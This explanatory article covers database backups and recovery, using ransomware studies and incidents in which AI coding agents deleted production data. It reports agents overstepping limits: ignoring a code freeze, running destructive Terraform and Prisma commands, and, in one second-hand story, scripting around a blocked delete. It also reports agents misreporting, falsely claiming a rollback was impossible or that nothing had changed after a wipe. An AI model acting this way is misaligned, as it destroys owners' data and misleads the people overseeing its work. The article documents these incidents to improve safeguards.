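The researchers suggest that companies with valuable data are more likely both to keep backups and to pay, so the last figure doesn't mean that a broken backup is worse than none. Their regression, which adjusts for revenue, insurance and several other factors, puts the odds of paying about 27 times lower with fully recoverable backups than with none. The unadjusted figures put them only about three times lower. The exact number is uncertain because the two estimates differ so much, but both associate fully recoverable backups with lower odds of paying.

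*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, again found that victims with fully recoverable backups paid ransoms less often. Partial or broken backups showed no benefit over having none, although the earlier regression had found some benefit from partial ones. The follow-up uses the same Dutch incidents, so it does not independently confirm the earlier finding, and the data do not show why the backups failed.

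Evidence from a few victims who were attacked twice comes closer to testing locks and separation. In 14 cases a second attack succeeded after a delay, and half of those victims paid the second time. Most of those who paid said their networks had no internal barriers, which let the attackers find and destroy the backups. Among those who didn't pay, at least two had improved their backups after the first attack, including with immutable copies, and recovered quickly. These cases are too few to measure an effect, but they fit the explanation that attackers could not reach the copies.

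A copy that survives criminals who are searching for it should usually survive an agent that deletes the wrong thing by mistake. The Dutch data record whether victims paid, which has no counterpart here. After an agent deletes data, there is nobody to buy it back from, so a surviving copy is, if anything, more valuable.

The comparison is weakest on detection. Ransomware attackers usually reveal the damage by demanding payment, whereas an agent's damage can go unnoticed until the last good copy has expired. The cases also show the risk of restoring too soon. Two victims restored their backups without cleaning their systems and were infected again within days. Similarly, a company that restores a database while the agent still has its token and instructions could lose the data again.

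### What locks cost

Vault Lock is free, but AWS charges for storage until each backup expires, and the company cannot lower the bill by deleting unwanted copies early. Thirty full nightly copies of a 200-gigabyte database take up six terabytes, though services that store only the changes need much less.

That also applies to copies it made by mistake. In *job retention forever in compliance vault lock*, a thread on AWS's user forum, a customer asks what can be done about a backup job with unlimited retention in a vault with a compliance lock. The answer is to close the account, which would also delete every other backup in it. A maximum retention limit on the vault guards against this for new backups but doesn't affect those already inside, so someone should check them before the grace time ends.

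An agent can also lock backups for too long by mistake. Anyone with permission to set retention dates in S3 can extend them, and Google allows retention periods of up to 100 years. A company that restricts which agents can delete backups should also restrict which ones can lock them.

Locked backups can also conflict with privacy law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in many cases require a company to erase their personal data, but nobody can remove one person's record from a compliance-locked backup. If a customer of the shop asks for erasure on 2 March, the copy from 1 March will contain her address until the end of the month. A common compromise is to keep retention short, record erasure requests outside the backups, and apply them again after any restore, which would otherwise bring her account back.

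Some systems instead encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy the key on request, which makes that customer's data unreadable in every copy at once. But an agent that can delete those keys can make all the backups unreadable, even with the retention lock in place.

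## DataTalks.Club, February 2026: snapshots deleted with the database

Many small projects have no locked vault and rely on the nightly backups made by a managed database service, which may delete them along with the database. Alexey Grigorev learned this on 26 February 2026, when an AI agent deleted the production system of DataTalks.Club, his online community for people learning data and machine learning engineering. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries from the community's courses.

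Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published a detailed account early in March. He filled in some gaps later in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

### The wrong state file

Grigorev manages his infrastructure with Terraform, a program that creates, changes or deletes cloud resources to match the networks, servers and databases described in his configuration files. Terraform keeps a record of existing resources in a state file. Without that file, it treats everything in the configuration as not yet built.

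Grigorev wanted to host a second website, AI Shipping Labs, on AWS, and used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to do it. The agent advised him to keep the new site's infrastructure separate from the course platform's. He overruled it because sharing a private network would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, so a single Terraform setup now covered both sites.

He was also working on a new laptop. He thought the state file was in S3, but it was on his old computer, so Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources instead of the five or six he expected. The agent was running in a mode that skips permission requests, and it had already created some of the resources when he stopped it. He told it to find these duplicates and delete only them.

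While the agent was doing that, Grigorev archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, including the real state file, and copied the archive to his new one. He told the agent about the archive so that it could compare the two sets of resources. He did not notice that the agent then unpacked it into the working folder, replacing the new state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform.

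The agent had trouble deleting some duplicates individually and proposed `terraform destroy` as "cleaner and simpler". This command deletes every resource listed in the state file. Grigorev believed that the file listed only duplicates and let the agent go ahead. The command deleted the database, the private network, the load balancers and the cluster that ran the application.

Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for someone to confirm. Grigorev's timeline mentions an auto-approve command, which skips that step. The list would have included the production database. He did in effect approve the deletion, but only by approving the command `terraform destroy`, which looks the same whether it will remove ten duplicates or a company's entire infrastructure. Requiring a person to approve destructive commands is a much weaker protection if that person doesn't see what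 will be deleted.

*Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, in Tom's Hardware, criticises the broad permissions Grigorev had given the agent. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) notes that users can set Claude Code to ask before it takes certain actions. Grigorev blames himself, not the agent.

### A snapshot that only AWS could see

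Grigorev was calm at first, because AWS made a snapshot of the database at 2:00 every night. But the console showed no snapshots. The event log recorded that morning's backup, but nothing opened when he clicked on it.

Around midnight Grigorev paid for a higher tier of support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and got a reply in 40 minutes. AWS confirmed that the request had deleted the database and every snapshot, but it found a snapshot on its own side that he could not see. That snapshot appeared in his account about 24 hours after the deletion. He created a new database from it, counted 1,943,200 rows in the table of students' answers, and put the platform back online on Friday evening.

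Grigorev writes that AWS "restored everything", but that may not be exactly right. If AWS used the snapshot from 2:00 on Thursday, it lacked up to 21 hours of submissions. He gives no row count from before the deletion to compare with the later one.

As with PocketOS, a copy that the customer did not know about saved the data. AWS is a little more open about its copy than Railway was. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* says that customers cannot recover automated backups deleted with a database, but it also asks anyone who has deleted a database by mistake to contact support immediately, because recovery "might be possible" for up to six days. A company can try this in an emergency but cannot rely on it.

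It probably also depends on whether automated backups existed. *Accidentally destroyed prod RDS via mis-configured Terraform*, a thread on AWS's user forum, describes a similar accident in 2025, apparently without an agent. A developer ran Terraform with auto-approve and deleted a production database whose automated backups seem to have been switched off. The only surviving copy was a snapshot that someone had made by hand in March, and restoring it left four months of data missing. Those who replied told the developer that AWS had no hidden copy to restore.

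### Backups that share the database's life

Both databases ran on RDS, Amazon's managed database service. In the interview, Grigorev said that deleting a database on AWS also deletes its backups. This is true of one kind of backup under the default settings:

| Backup | When someone deletes the database | What can remove it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Automated backups, default setting | RDS deletes them immediately | Nothing is left to remove |
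| Automated backups, with the option to retain them | RDS keeps them for the rest of their retention period | Expiry, or a separate command |
| Automated backups replicated to another region | RDS keeps them | Expiry, or a separate command |
| Final snapshot | RDS makes one unless the request skips it | A separate command |
| Snapshots made by hand | RDS keeps them | A separate command |

Automated backups allow point-in-time recovery. Since 2018, customers have been able to keep them after deleting a database, an option AWS announced in *Amazon RDS Automated Backups Can Now Be Retained After Database Deletion*. Customers have to request this, because RDS removes the backups immediately by default, according to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*. Retained backups still expire, and RDS doesn't create new ones to replace them, so AWS strongly suggests in *Retaining automated backups* that customers also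 take a final snapshot. AWS told Grigorev that his request had clearly asked it to delete everything, so the request presumably skipped the final snapshot too.

According to OpenFabr's copy of the Terraform reference, Terraform by default deletes a database's automated backups along with the database and leaves deletion protection off. AWS, by contrast, turns deletion protection on for databases that people create in its console. An engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, called the backup default surprising in *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances* and expected it to catch users at the worst time, when they thought they had backups and found they did not. Railway's API similarly had less protection than its dashboard. In both cases, an agent is more likely to use the less protected tool.

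Customers who use the separate AWS Backup service may have some protection. According to Broadcom's *Deleting RDS DB Instance fails with "NoDeleteAutomatedBackups must be specified"*, when a database instance has automated backups tied to one of that service's recovery points, AWS refuses to delete the instance unless the request states that the automated backups should be kept.

A backup that the service deletes along with the database fails the independence test when an agent deletes the database. A manual snapshot is safer because the agent would need a separate command to delete it. But if the same Terraform setup manages the snapshot, `terraform destroy` may delete it too. An agent cleaning up old snapshots could also delete it directly, so a locked copy is safer still.

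### What deletion protection stops

After the accident, Grigorev turned on deletion protection, a database setting that makes AWS reject any request to delete the database, whether it comes from the console, the command line or Terraform. The setting would probably have saved the database in February, because `terraform destroy` would have failed when it reached the database, giving him a reason to ask what the agent was deleting.

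But anyone with permission to modify the database can turn the setting off with one command, without causing an outage. In the Rootly interview, Grigorev recalls a social media post about an agent whose delete command was blocked, so it wrote a Python script to do the same thing. The story is second-hand, but an agent that gets an error from RDS could just as easily turn off the protection and try again. The setting also covers only the database as a whole, so an agent logged in to the database can still drop a table or delete every row.

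Grigorev also added Terraform's own safeguard, `prevent_destroy`. According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, Terraform then rejects any plan that would destroy the database, including one from `terraform destroy`. But the rule exists only in the configuration files, so if someone removes the database's entry from them, the rule disappears too, and Terraform deletes the database the next time it applies the configuration. A mix-up like Grigorev's could have the same result if the production state file were used with a configuration that did not mention the database. An agent that calls AWS directly bypasses the rule.

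Neither setting replaces a copy stored elsewhere, so Grigorev now also exports the latest backup to S3 every night as files that depend on neither the database nor Terraform. He has turned on versioning, which keeps older versions of a file after a deletion. He keeps the files in the same AWS account because he did not want the work of running a second one. Another `terraform destroy` would probably not delete them, but an agent with full access to the account could.

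### A restore test every night

Grigorev admits that he had not fully tested restoring before the accident. He has since automated it:

1. At 2:00, AWS makes its regular automated backup.
2. At about 3:00, a small program creates a new database from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes.
3. A second program runs a simple query on the new database, such as `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM email`, which counts the rows in one table.
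4. If the query works, the program stops the new database without deleting it, so that Grigorev pays for storage but not for computing.
5. The previous day's copy is then no longer needed, and the system deletes it.

The test leaves him with a recent copy that he can start if production fails. This copy is a separate database, so it wouldn't be deleted with the production database as the snapshots were. It can be up to a day old, like any nightly backup.

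The arrangement has two weaknesses. The nightly test restores the automated backup, which RDS deletes with the database by default. The export to S3 should survive that, but restoring it requires a separate script that rebuilds a database from the files. Grigorev uses the script when he wants production data on his own computer, which also tests the export, but probably at irregular intervals. He would learn more from restoring the export every night, since he would need that copy after another accident like February's.

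The other weakness is that a program now deletes a database every night. If someone changes how the copies are named, the program could delete the wrong database. Deletion protection on the production database is a good safeguard, provided the program has no permission to turn it off.

The count query shows only that the database starts, accepts a login and has a readable table called `email`. Even a count of zero passes unless the program compares it with an expected number. The query cannot detect an empty table of students' answers or a backup that is three weeks old. It also misses an agent overwriting every email address with the same one, because the count doesn't change.

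### GitLab, January 2017

GitLab's data loss in 2017 is the best-known example of backups that nobody had tested. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes a main database and a second one that copied its changes. Late on January 31, the second had fallen behind, and an engineer tried to clear its data folder and start again. He ran the command on the main database by mistake and stopped it after a second or two. By then, according to GitLab's first report, only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes remained.

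People often tell the story as one in which every backup had silently failed. The postmortem describes four methods, each with a different problem:

| Method | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Nightly export to S3 | The export program was for version 9.2 of the PostgreSQL database software, and the database ran 9.6. Every export failed and the S3 bucket was empty. |
| Snapshots of the servers' disks | GitLab had never turned them on for the database servers, because it assumed the other methods were enough. |
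| The second database | Engineers had already wiped its data while trying to repair it. |
| Snapshots for the test system | These worked, but GitLab made them only once a day, and not for disaster recovery. |

Only the nightly export had failed without anyone noticing. The receiving mail server had rejected its error emails because they lacked the required authentication. GitLab concluded that nobody had tested the exports regularly because nobody had been responsible for doing so.

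About six hours before the accident, an engineer happened to make an extra snapshot for the test system because he wanted fresh data for an unrelated experiment. Without it, GitLab would have lost almost 24 hours of changes. Instead, it lost everything written to the database after 17:20, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code survived because GitLab stored it separately, and the company later used it to recreate the missing projects in a basic form, without their issues.

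The recovery took about 18 hours, nearly all of it spent copying data from the test system's cheap, slow disks. When GitLab loaded a snapshot into the test system, it removed all the webhooks (users' instructions to notify another service when something happens) so that the test system would not send real notifications. The restored database therefore had no webhooks, which a count of users or projects would not have revealed. GitLab had to retrieve them from a separate copy of the original snapshot.

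### A ladder of checks

The checks below become more demanding from top to bottom, and each can pass while the next one fails:

| Check | A fault it would find | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The backup job finished | The job crashed | The job saved an empty file |
| The file is readable | Part of the file is damaged | The installed software is too old to load it |
| The database starts | The decryption key is missing | A table is empty |
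| Row counts and checksums match | Rows are missing or altered | The application's password no longer works |
| The application works | The webhooks are gone | The restore takes four days |
| Someone has measured the recovery time | The disks are too slow | The next backup fails |

GitLab found that error messages are not reliable enough for the first check. An alarm for missing backups is safer, and GitLab now has one. A restore test can have the same problem. AWS's *Restore testing* describes a feature that restores backups on a schedule but leaves out any database with no eligible backup. If backups have stopped, the test may therefore report no failure for that database. To catch this, somebody has to compare the list of tested databases with the list of databases that exist.

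Software can check whether a backup is readable without restoring it. PostgreSQL's *pg_verifybackup*, for example, compares the backup's files with a list that the server made at the time of the backup. Its manual page still tells users to perform test restores and check that the data looks correct.

Comparing row counts and checksums is difficult because the original keeps changing. A checksum is a short value computed from the data, and it almost certainly changes if even one character does. If the shop in the earlier example restores its 02:00 backup at 03:00 and compares the restored customer table with the live one, they will differ because customers placed orders in between. The shop could compute the original's checksum at the moment of the backup, or compare only records that should no longer change. For DataTalks.Club, the answers from finished courses would suit the second method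 well. A match shows that the copy is faithful, but the checksums will also match if an agent corrupted the original before the backup.

Someone who knows the data can often notice problems that a checksum can't detect. The day after GitLab's accident, Marco Arment, who makes the podcast app Overcast, described his routine in *Automatically test your database backups* (2017). A cheap server restores his latest backup every day and emails him the number of users, the time since the newest one signed up, and recent episode titles from podcasts he listens to. He can tell at a glance if the numbers look odd, and the newest sign-up shows how old the data is.

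To check the application, someone has to run it on the restored copy, log in and try what customers do. A restored copy of a shop may send real emails or charge real cards, a risk that GitLab's webhooks illustrate, but removing the settings that allow this means testing something other than the backup. Running the copy on a network with no outside access avoids both problems.

Recovery time should include everything between the damage and a working service. Grigorev's nightly restore takes half an hour at most, yet in February he was offline for about a day, mostly because he was waiting for AWS. He also had to rebuild the network and load balancers, which his test doesn't cover. AWS's restore-testing feature records how long each restore takes and can pick an older backup at random, which is useful because slow corruption may make the latest copy worthless. But checking the restored data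 is optional, and customers have to supply the check.

GitLab now tests its backups at most of these levels. According to its disaster recovery policy, it restores its main databases to a chosen point in time every day and queries the result. Every hour, it also restores a randomly selected disk of code and checks for recent commits. Four times a year, staff rehearse a disaster and measure both the recovery time and the recovery point. GitLab does not test restores of uploaded files because it considers versioning and soft delete sufficient.

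The tests can fail unnoticed too. A GitLab engineer remarked in a later issue about the company's subscription database that the verification part of the backup test did not seem to be running. Arment worried that he might not notice if the daily emails stopped, so he fills in his weekly spreadsheet of business statistics from the restored backup and can't finish it if the restores stop.

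## Replit, July 2025: the agent said a rollback was impossible

A working restore point doesn't help if its owner believes it no longer exists. In July 2025, an AI agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database and then wrongly told him that he could not get it back.

Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies. He was building an app for it on Replit, a platform where users describe what they want and an agent writes the code and sets up the database. About nine days in, he declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without his permission. The freeze was only an instruction in the chat, because Replit had no setting to enforce it. When he returned to the project, the records were gone.

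According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. These figures seem to come from the agent's own admission, parts of which appear in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, so they may be unreliable too. The agent could delete live data during development because the test and live versions of the app shared one database, which Lemkin had not expected.

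Reports of the case also mention about 4,000 invented people, who were separate from the deleted records. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) lists them among the agent's other errors, which Lemkin described in a video. A rollback restores whatever the database contained at the restore point, including any fictional people the agent had already added.

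The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that the agent had destroyed every version of the data. According to the engineer Vanlightly, Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* dates Lemkin's post announcing this to 18 July and The Register dates it to 19 July, perhaps because of time zones, so he probably had the data back within about a day.

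Press accounts differed on who restored the data. Fortune wrote that Lemkin recovered it manually, while a Fast Company article, quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credited Replit. Both could be describing Lemkin's use of Replit's rollback feature. None of these accounts compares the restored records with the originals.

### Replit's response

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" on 20 July and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, NDTV reported. Over the weekend, his team had begun giving each app separate development and production databases. Replit also planned a mode in which users could discuss changes without the agent making any. The company added in *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* that the agent would now consult the documentation before answering.

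That last change addresses the false claim most directly. SaaStr writes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. If so, its answer was a guess. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback also reverts database changes, and suggested that Lemkin should have read the manual. He could have, but Replit sells its service to people who don't write software, and many of them will ask the agent instead.

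Replit took longer to separate the databases of some older apps. When someone copied an app under the old system, the copy connected to the original's database, so an agent working on the copy could presumably still damage the original's data. Replit shut down these shared databases only on 8 June 2026, according to its *Production databases*.

### Why the old versions survived

Neon, which hosted Replit's databases, had explained in May 2025 how the rollback worked. Each checkpoint consisted of a git commit for the code and a timestamp for the database. Neon kept the history of every change to the data, typically for up to seven days, so it could reconstruct the database as it was at any checkpoint in that period.

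Two techniques make this possible with few resources. One is copy-on-write storage, which divides data into blocks. When a block changes, the system writes a new version and keeps the old one, and the earlier and later states share all unchanged blocks. The other is the database branch, a separate version of the database that starts from a chosen moment and can then change independently.

Suppose the online shop's customer table fills four blocks, A to D, and the number after each letter is the block's version:

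| Time | Event | New blocks | Current table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The platform saves a checkpoint | None | A1, B1, C1, D1 |
| 14:20 | A customer changes her address | B2 | A1, B2, C1, D1 |
| 14:40 | A new customer signs up | D2 | A1, B2, C1, D2 |
| 15:00 | The agent deletes every row | A2, B3, C2, D3 | A2, B3, C2, D3 |
| 15:10 | Another customer signs up | D4 | A2, B3, C2, D4 |

At 15:20 an engineer asks for the table as it stood at 14:59. The system creates a branch that points to A1, B2, C1 and D2, the newest versions from before that time. It copies no data, so branching a large database takes little longer than branching a small one. She can inspect the branch while the live database keeps running, then make the branch the live database.

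If she chose the 14:00 checkpoint instead, she would lose the address change and the 14:40 sign-up. Neither restore would include the customer who signed up at 15:10, so she would have to copy that record from the damaged version. The system has stored eleven blocks, whereas five full copies of the table would have needed twenty.

Neon can restore a database to any moment, not just a checkpoint, because it keeps a log of changes. Ordinary databases also keep such a log, but mainly to protect their data files. Neon's *WAL + S3* describes a system in which the log is the permanent record and the data files are a cache computed from it. Point-in-time recovery to 14:59 then means applying the log only up to that time.

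This makes the agent's claim to have destroyed every version implausible. A command that deletes rows adds blocks A2 to D3, or an entry in the log, but doesn't remove A1. To erase the history, the agent would have needed control of Neon's storage, and Replit presumably kept the credentials for that to itself.

*Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, by Replit engineers Brewster and Chávez, explains that Replit also uses copy-on-write for project files, which it keeps on virtual disks in Google's cloud. *Lessons from Replit and Tiger Data on Storage for Agentic Experimentation* (Freedman, 2025) describes the disks' blocks as 16-megabyte objects that never change once written, so a 4-kilobyte edit can mean storing another 16 megabytes. Freedman works for a company that sells a competing design. Replit's design is wasteful for a database with many small scattered changes, but it improved on the previous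 system. Replit wrote in an earlier post that every change to a file had required a full snapshot, and that these snapshots used about half of its processing power.

The shared blocks are also a weakness. If the storage system lost block C1, every state of the table before 15:00 would be incomplete, so a company still needs a copy elsewhere.

### Checking the storage system instead of asking the agent

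Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim. A person who believes such a claim may let the restore point expire. With a seven-day history, the shop can return to 14:59 on Monday only until 14:59 the following Monday. With a six-hour history, the shortest that Replit now offers, the deadline is 20:59 the same evening. If someone removes a whole production database, Replit can recover it for seven days, but only if the customer contacts support.

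Delay is expensive even before the deadline, because somebody has to merge whatever customers and staff enter after the deletion into the restored version.

A false report that a restore has succeeded can be just as harmful, because people stop looking for a better copy. A message quoted in the Replit forum thread *LOL, "I have some concerning news about your existing data"... Database gone* told a user that all the data tables were empty, and that the users table had been empty too, "which I've now restored with a default user". Adding a default user did not bring back any of the lost records. Someone replied to ask whether the message came from a Replit employee or the agent, and pointed out that Replit kept backups for point-in-time recovery. The user also had another copy of the data.

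An agent's statement about a backup is text generated by a language model. It may be based on a query the agent has just run, outdated documentation or nothing at all, and readers can rarely tell which from the wording. Even a detailed confession doesn't establish whether the data can be recovered. Analytics India Magazine reported that there was no way to reverse the deletion and cited the AI's "own logs" as confirmation, although the rollback worked.

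Better evidence comes from the system that stores the data. Someone should check the recovery period in the settings, open a branch or test restore from just before the damage, and search it for a record that should be there. Neon (2025) added a button that lets customers browse and query the data as it was at a chosen moment, before they restore it. The agent can suggest queries, but a person should run them, or at least see the unedited results.

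An empty list of backups does not prove that the data is lost either, as PocketOS and DataTalks.Club found, so the owner should quickly ask the provider's staff whether they can restore it.

Replit's rollback also resets the agent's memory to the checkpoint, so the agent has no record of the deletion or of instructions given after that point. An owner who wants to investigate should save the conversation before rolling back, and afterwards repeat any instruction that still matters, such as a freeze.

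### What a rollback covers now

Replit has changed what a rollback covers at least twice since the accident, so an answer based on old documentation could easily be wrong:

| Documentation from | Effect of a checkpoint rollback on the database |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Reverts database changes |
| May 2026 | Leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects "Database", which restores only the development database |
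| November 2026 | Restores the development database together with the files |

The middle row comes from Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*. A user who kept the default settings at that time would have restored the old code but kept the damaged data. Replit's *Data recovery*, from July 2026, still told users to make sure they selected "Database". The current version of that guidance removes this problem, and the confirmation message now lists everything the rollback will change.

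Checkpoint rollback, the feature that saved Lemkin's data, does not restore the production database today. Production has its own point-in-time recovery, which is on by default and keeps seven days of history. Customers can shorten this to six hours or turn recovery off, and those on the more expensive plans can extend it to 28 days. Replit's instructions include no step between choosing a time and replacing the live data. After a restore, the customer can go further back but not forward, so choosing too early a time can permanently lose good data.

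In September 2026, Replit (2026) introduced daily backups of production databases, which customers have to turn on. The backups don't depend on the point-in-time history. Replit archives a database after 24 hours without use and skips the daily backups while it is archived. Replit doesn't promise in its documentation that the backups survive if a customer removes the database, and it tells customers to back up important data first.

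Since February 2026 the agent has been able to query production data, but only in read-only mode, according to Replit (2026). These protections are still necessary because the agent can damage that data indirectly. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to production, so a column that the agent removed in development can also disappear from the live database. Replit warns about changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but a user who can't read the code may approve them anyway. The published app, which the agent wrote, also has write access to production, so a faulty clean-up function could delete customer records without the agent ever connecting to the live database.

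### Code and data from different moments

Because Replit restores production data and code separately, a user can end up with versions that don't fit together. Suppose the shop's customer table has a `name` column at 10:00, when the platform saves a checkpoint. At 11:00 the agent replaces it with `first_name` and `last_name`, updates the code to match and publishes both with the user's approval. At 15:00 a fault in the app deletes the customers. The result of a recovery depends on which versions the engineer combines:

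| Code | Production data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From 10:00 | From 10:00 | The shop works, but has lost five hours of writes |
| From 10:00 | From 14:59 | The code asks for `name`, which no longer exists |
| Current | From 10:00 | The code asks for `first_name`, which does not exist yet |
| Current | From 14:59 | The shop works with almost no lost writes, until the fault recurs |

Landgraf and Soto (2025), in *Build Checkpoints For Your Agent Using Neon Snapshots*, warn that reverting code without data can cause broken queries and failed migrations (scripted changes to a database's structure). They take a database snapshot after every change the agent makes and restore the code and data together. They keep the list of snapshots in a second database, so the list also survives if an agent deletes the app's data.

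Restoring the code and the database to the same moment is the safest way to make them match, but it can discard good data. In the example, the last combination is best if the engineer first disables the faulty function. If she needs the 10:00 version, Replit's instructions are to restore the production database, roll back to the matching checkpoint and publish again. After the database is restored, the current code runs on the old data until she publishes, so she should take the shop offline for that period.

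Mismatches between data and code are harder to notice when they don't produce an error. Suppose the agent had instead changed the shop's prices from dollars to cents without renaming the column. An item that costs $20 was stored as 20 before the change and as 2000 after it. If the engineer restores the old data but keeps the new code, the shop opens normally and sells the item for 20 cents.

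## Restores that bring back only part of the data

A restore can go as planned and still leave records missing. This seems to have happened after Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 reset the live database of a developer's personal website. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the accident to 28 July 2026 and quotes a Reddit post by the developer, Alone_Ad_3375, about trying Claude Code and losing the entire database "within 10 mins".

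The site kept its data with Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases. It also used Prisma, a tool that changes a database's structure through migrations. The fullest retelling of the post is a Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). The developer had connected the agent directly to production and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure, with the production database's address as the `--shadow-database-url` setting.

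A shadow database is scratch space where Prisma replays the migrations. Prisma's post *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that Prisma empties it at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself, but many hosting companies don't allow that, so the user has to supply an address. Prisma's documentation warns against using the main database's address for this, and the latest version of Prisma has no shadow database.

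The reset affected all 22 tables. According to Antipov, the site lost nearly 130 records describing software tools, 21 comparison setups, and its user accounts, reviews and likes. The project's files contained none of the database's data. Prisma then rebuilt the database's structure from an out-of-date migrations folder, but it didn't recreate the tables for blog posts and API keys because no migration in the folder mentioned them.

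Backups restored part of the data, and the developer filled in some of the rest from other sources. Neither Antipov nor the AI Incident Database gives the backups' age or lists what stayed lost. The backups may have been old or missing some tables. The developer could presumably write the tool descriptions again, but not the visitors' reviews.

### New records in an emptied database

Replacing a damaged database with an older copy loses the writes made between the backup and the damage. An emptied database often keeps accepting new records, and the restore discards those too.

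In Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, a software company describes having this problem after a Claude Code agent ran the same Prisma command on its production database. The agent had picked up the production credentials from a settings file that someone had left in a working folder. Just before running the command, it wrote that it would do "Read-only checks only". Afterwards it reported that production was healthy and it had changed nothing.

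The first new user account appeared 72 seconds after the command. Wisp learned of the damage because a returning user got a new account. By the time its staff looked, the user table held three rows, all created after the wipe. The Opus 5 agent, by contrast, stopped within minutes and told the developer that it had destroyed the database.

In Wisp's case, the agent entered the production address for both settings through a variable named `PROD`. Press reports say that Opus 5 mistook production for a test database, but that would be the wrong description here. The agent misunderstood what the command does, so a "production" label would not have corrected its mistake.

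Those three accounts make a restore harder. The restored table will contain a returning customer's original account, and if she now has a new one under the same email address, a database that allows only one account per address will reject the second. Somebody has to decide which account to keep and move any new orders to it.

In May 2026, a Railway customer faced the same problem on a larger scale. *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command* (bushmasterhtps, 2026) describes an accidental run of a Prisma shadow database command that removed about nine months of records. It does not mention an agent. The customer had rebuilt the empty tables to get the business working again, and new data was coming in, so they asked Railway to restore any older version as a separate copy and not overwrite the live database. The customer had no backups, and Railway did not restore any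 of the data.

### A dropped schema on an intact volume

Another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked for help in spring 2026 after a `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE` command ran on a production database. The customer doesn't mention an agent. In PostgreSQL, this command deletes a schema, which is a named group of tables, and everything in it. The database held the booking, customer and financial records of a children's science education business.

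The customer had read that Railway recovered PocketOS's data from disaster backups and asked for the same check. The reply pinned as the solution distinguished the two accidents. PocketOS's agent had deleted a volume, an infrastructure event that Railway has safeguards for. Here the volume was intact, and the database had carried out a valid command. The reply refers to Railway in the third person, so it may not come from an employee, but Railway similarly told bushmasterhtps that it does not restore data after "user-initiated actions". In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake* (azarapersi), Railway's support bot gave the same refusal and added that Railway does not manage the databases its customers run.

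The distinction explains why some safeguards did nothing. Railway's 48-hour recovery window starts only when somebody deletes a volume. At the storage level, dropping a schema only changes files on the volume, so it doesn't start the window.

This explains less about the disaster backups, since any copy of the volume from the day before would have contained the schema. If Railway had such a copy, the obstacle was its policy, although according to the pinned reply the issue was not willingness to help. The phrase "user-initiated" doesn't clearly distinguish the cases either, because PocketOS's agent had also sent a valid request with the customer's own token.

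docrocket-mad suggested that Railway's documentation should warn customers that its backups don't protect against a drop inside the database. That would go too far. A scheduled volume backup would have held the schema as it stood when Railway made the backup, but this customer had none. The safeguards that Railway offers compare roughly like this:

| Damage | 48-hour window | Scheduled volume backups | Point-in-time recovery |
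|---|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes the volume | Restores it | Not safe to count on | Not safe to count on |
| A command drops a schema | No help | Restore the last backup's version | Restores the moment before |
| A program writes wrong values for days | No help | Help if a clean copy has not expired | Helps if the archive reaches back far enough |

docrocket-mad had copied the database's files before restarting anything and was trying to decode the lost records from the log. The thread ends before the outcome. Copying the damaged files was a good idea, because a failed repair can destroy evidence and good records that the damage had spared. Railway gave similar advice in siriuswitje (2026), in *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*, where a customer said that Railway's own agent had attached an empty volume during a recovery. The original data was still there but its log was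 corrupt, and the reply recommended a backup before the repair. The customer answered that the cheaper Hobby plan did not allow backups, although Railway's bot told azarapersi that it does.

### Atlassian, April 2022

Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira and the document system Confluence, had recent backups and tested them, but still needed up to two weeks to restore some customers' sites after a script, not an AI agent, deleted them. (A site holds a customer's Atlassian products, with their users and settings.) According to Atlassian's post-incident review (2022), engineers wanted to remove an old app from customers' sites, but the team requesting the deletion supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of the app's. The deletion API accepted both kinds and gave no warning. On 5 April, the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes.

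Atlassian could return any of its data stores to an earlier moment within the last 30 days. However, each store held the data of many customers, and more than 99% of them were still working normally. Rolling back a whole store would have brought back the deleted sites but erased other customers' recent work. Restoring all customers to a new environment would also have erased that work. Atlassian had procedures for recovering a single site, but no automated way to put hundreds back into a system that other customers were using.

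Atlassian's engineers had to extract each site's records from the backups of many separate stores. Their first method had about 70 mostly sequential steps and started by creating a new site to receive the old data. The new site had new identifiers, but the restored records still contained the old ones, so engineers had to replace them throughout, including in apps made by other companies. A batch of sites took about 48 hours. Atlassian estimated that the whole recovery would have taken three weeks at that rate.

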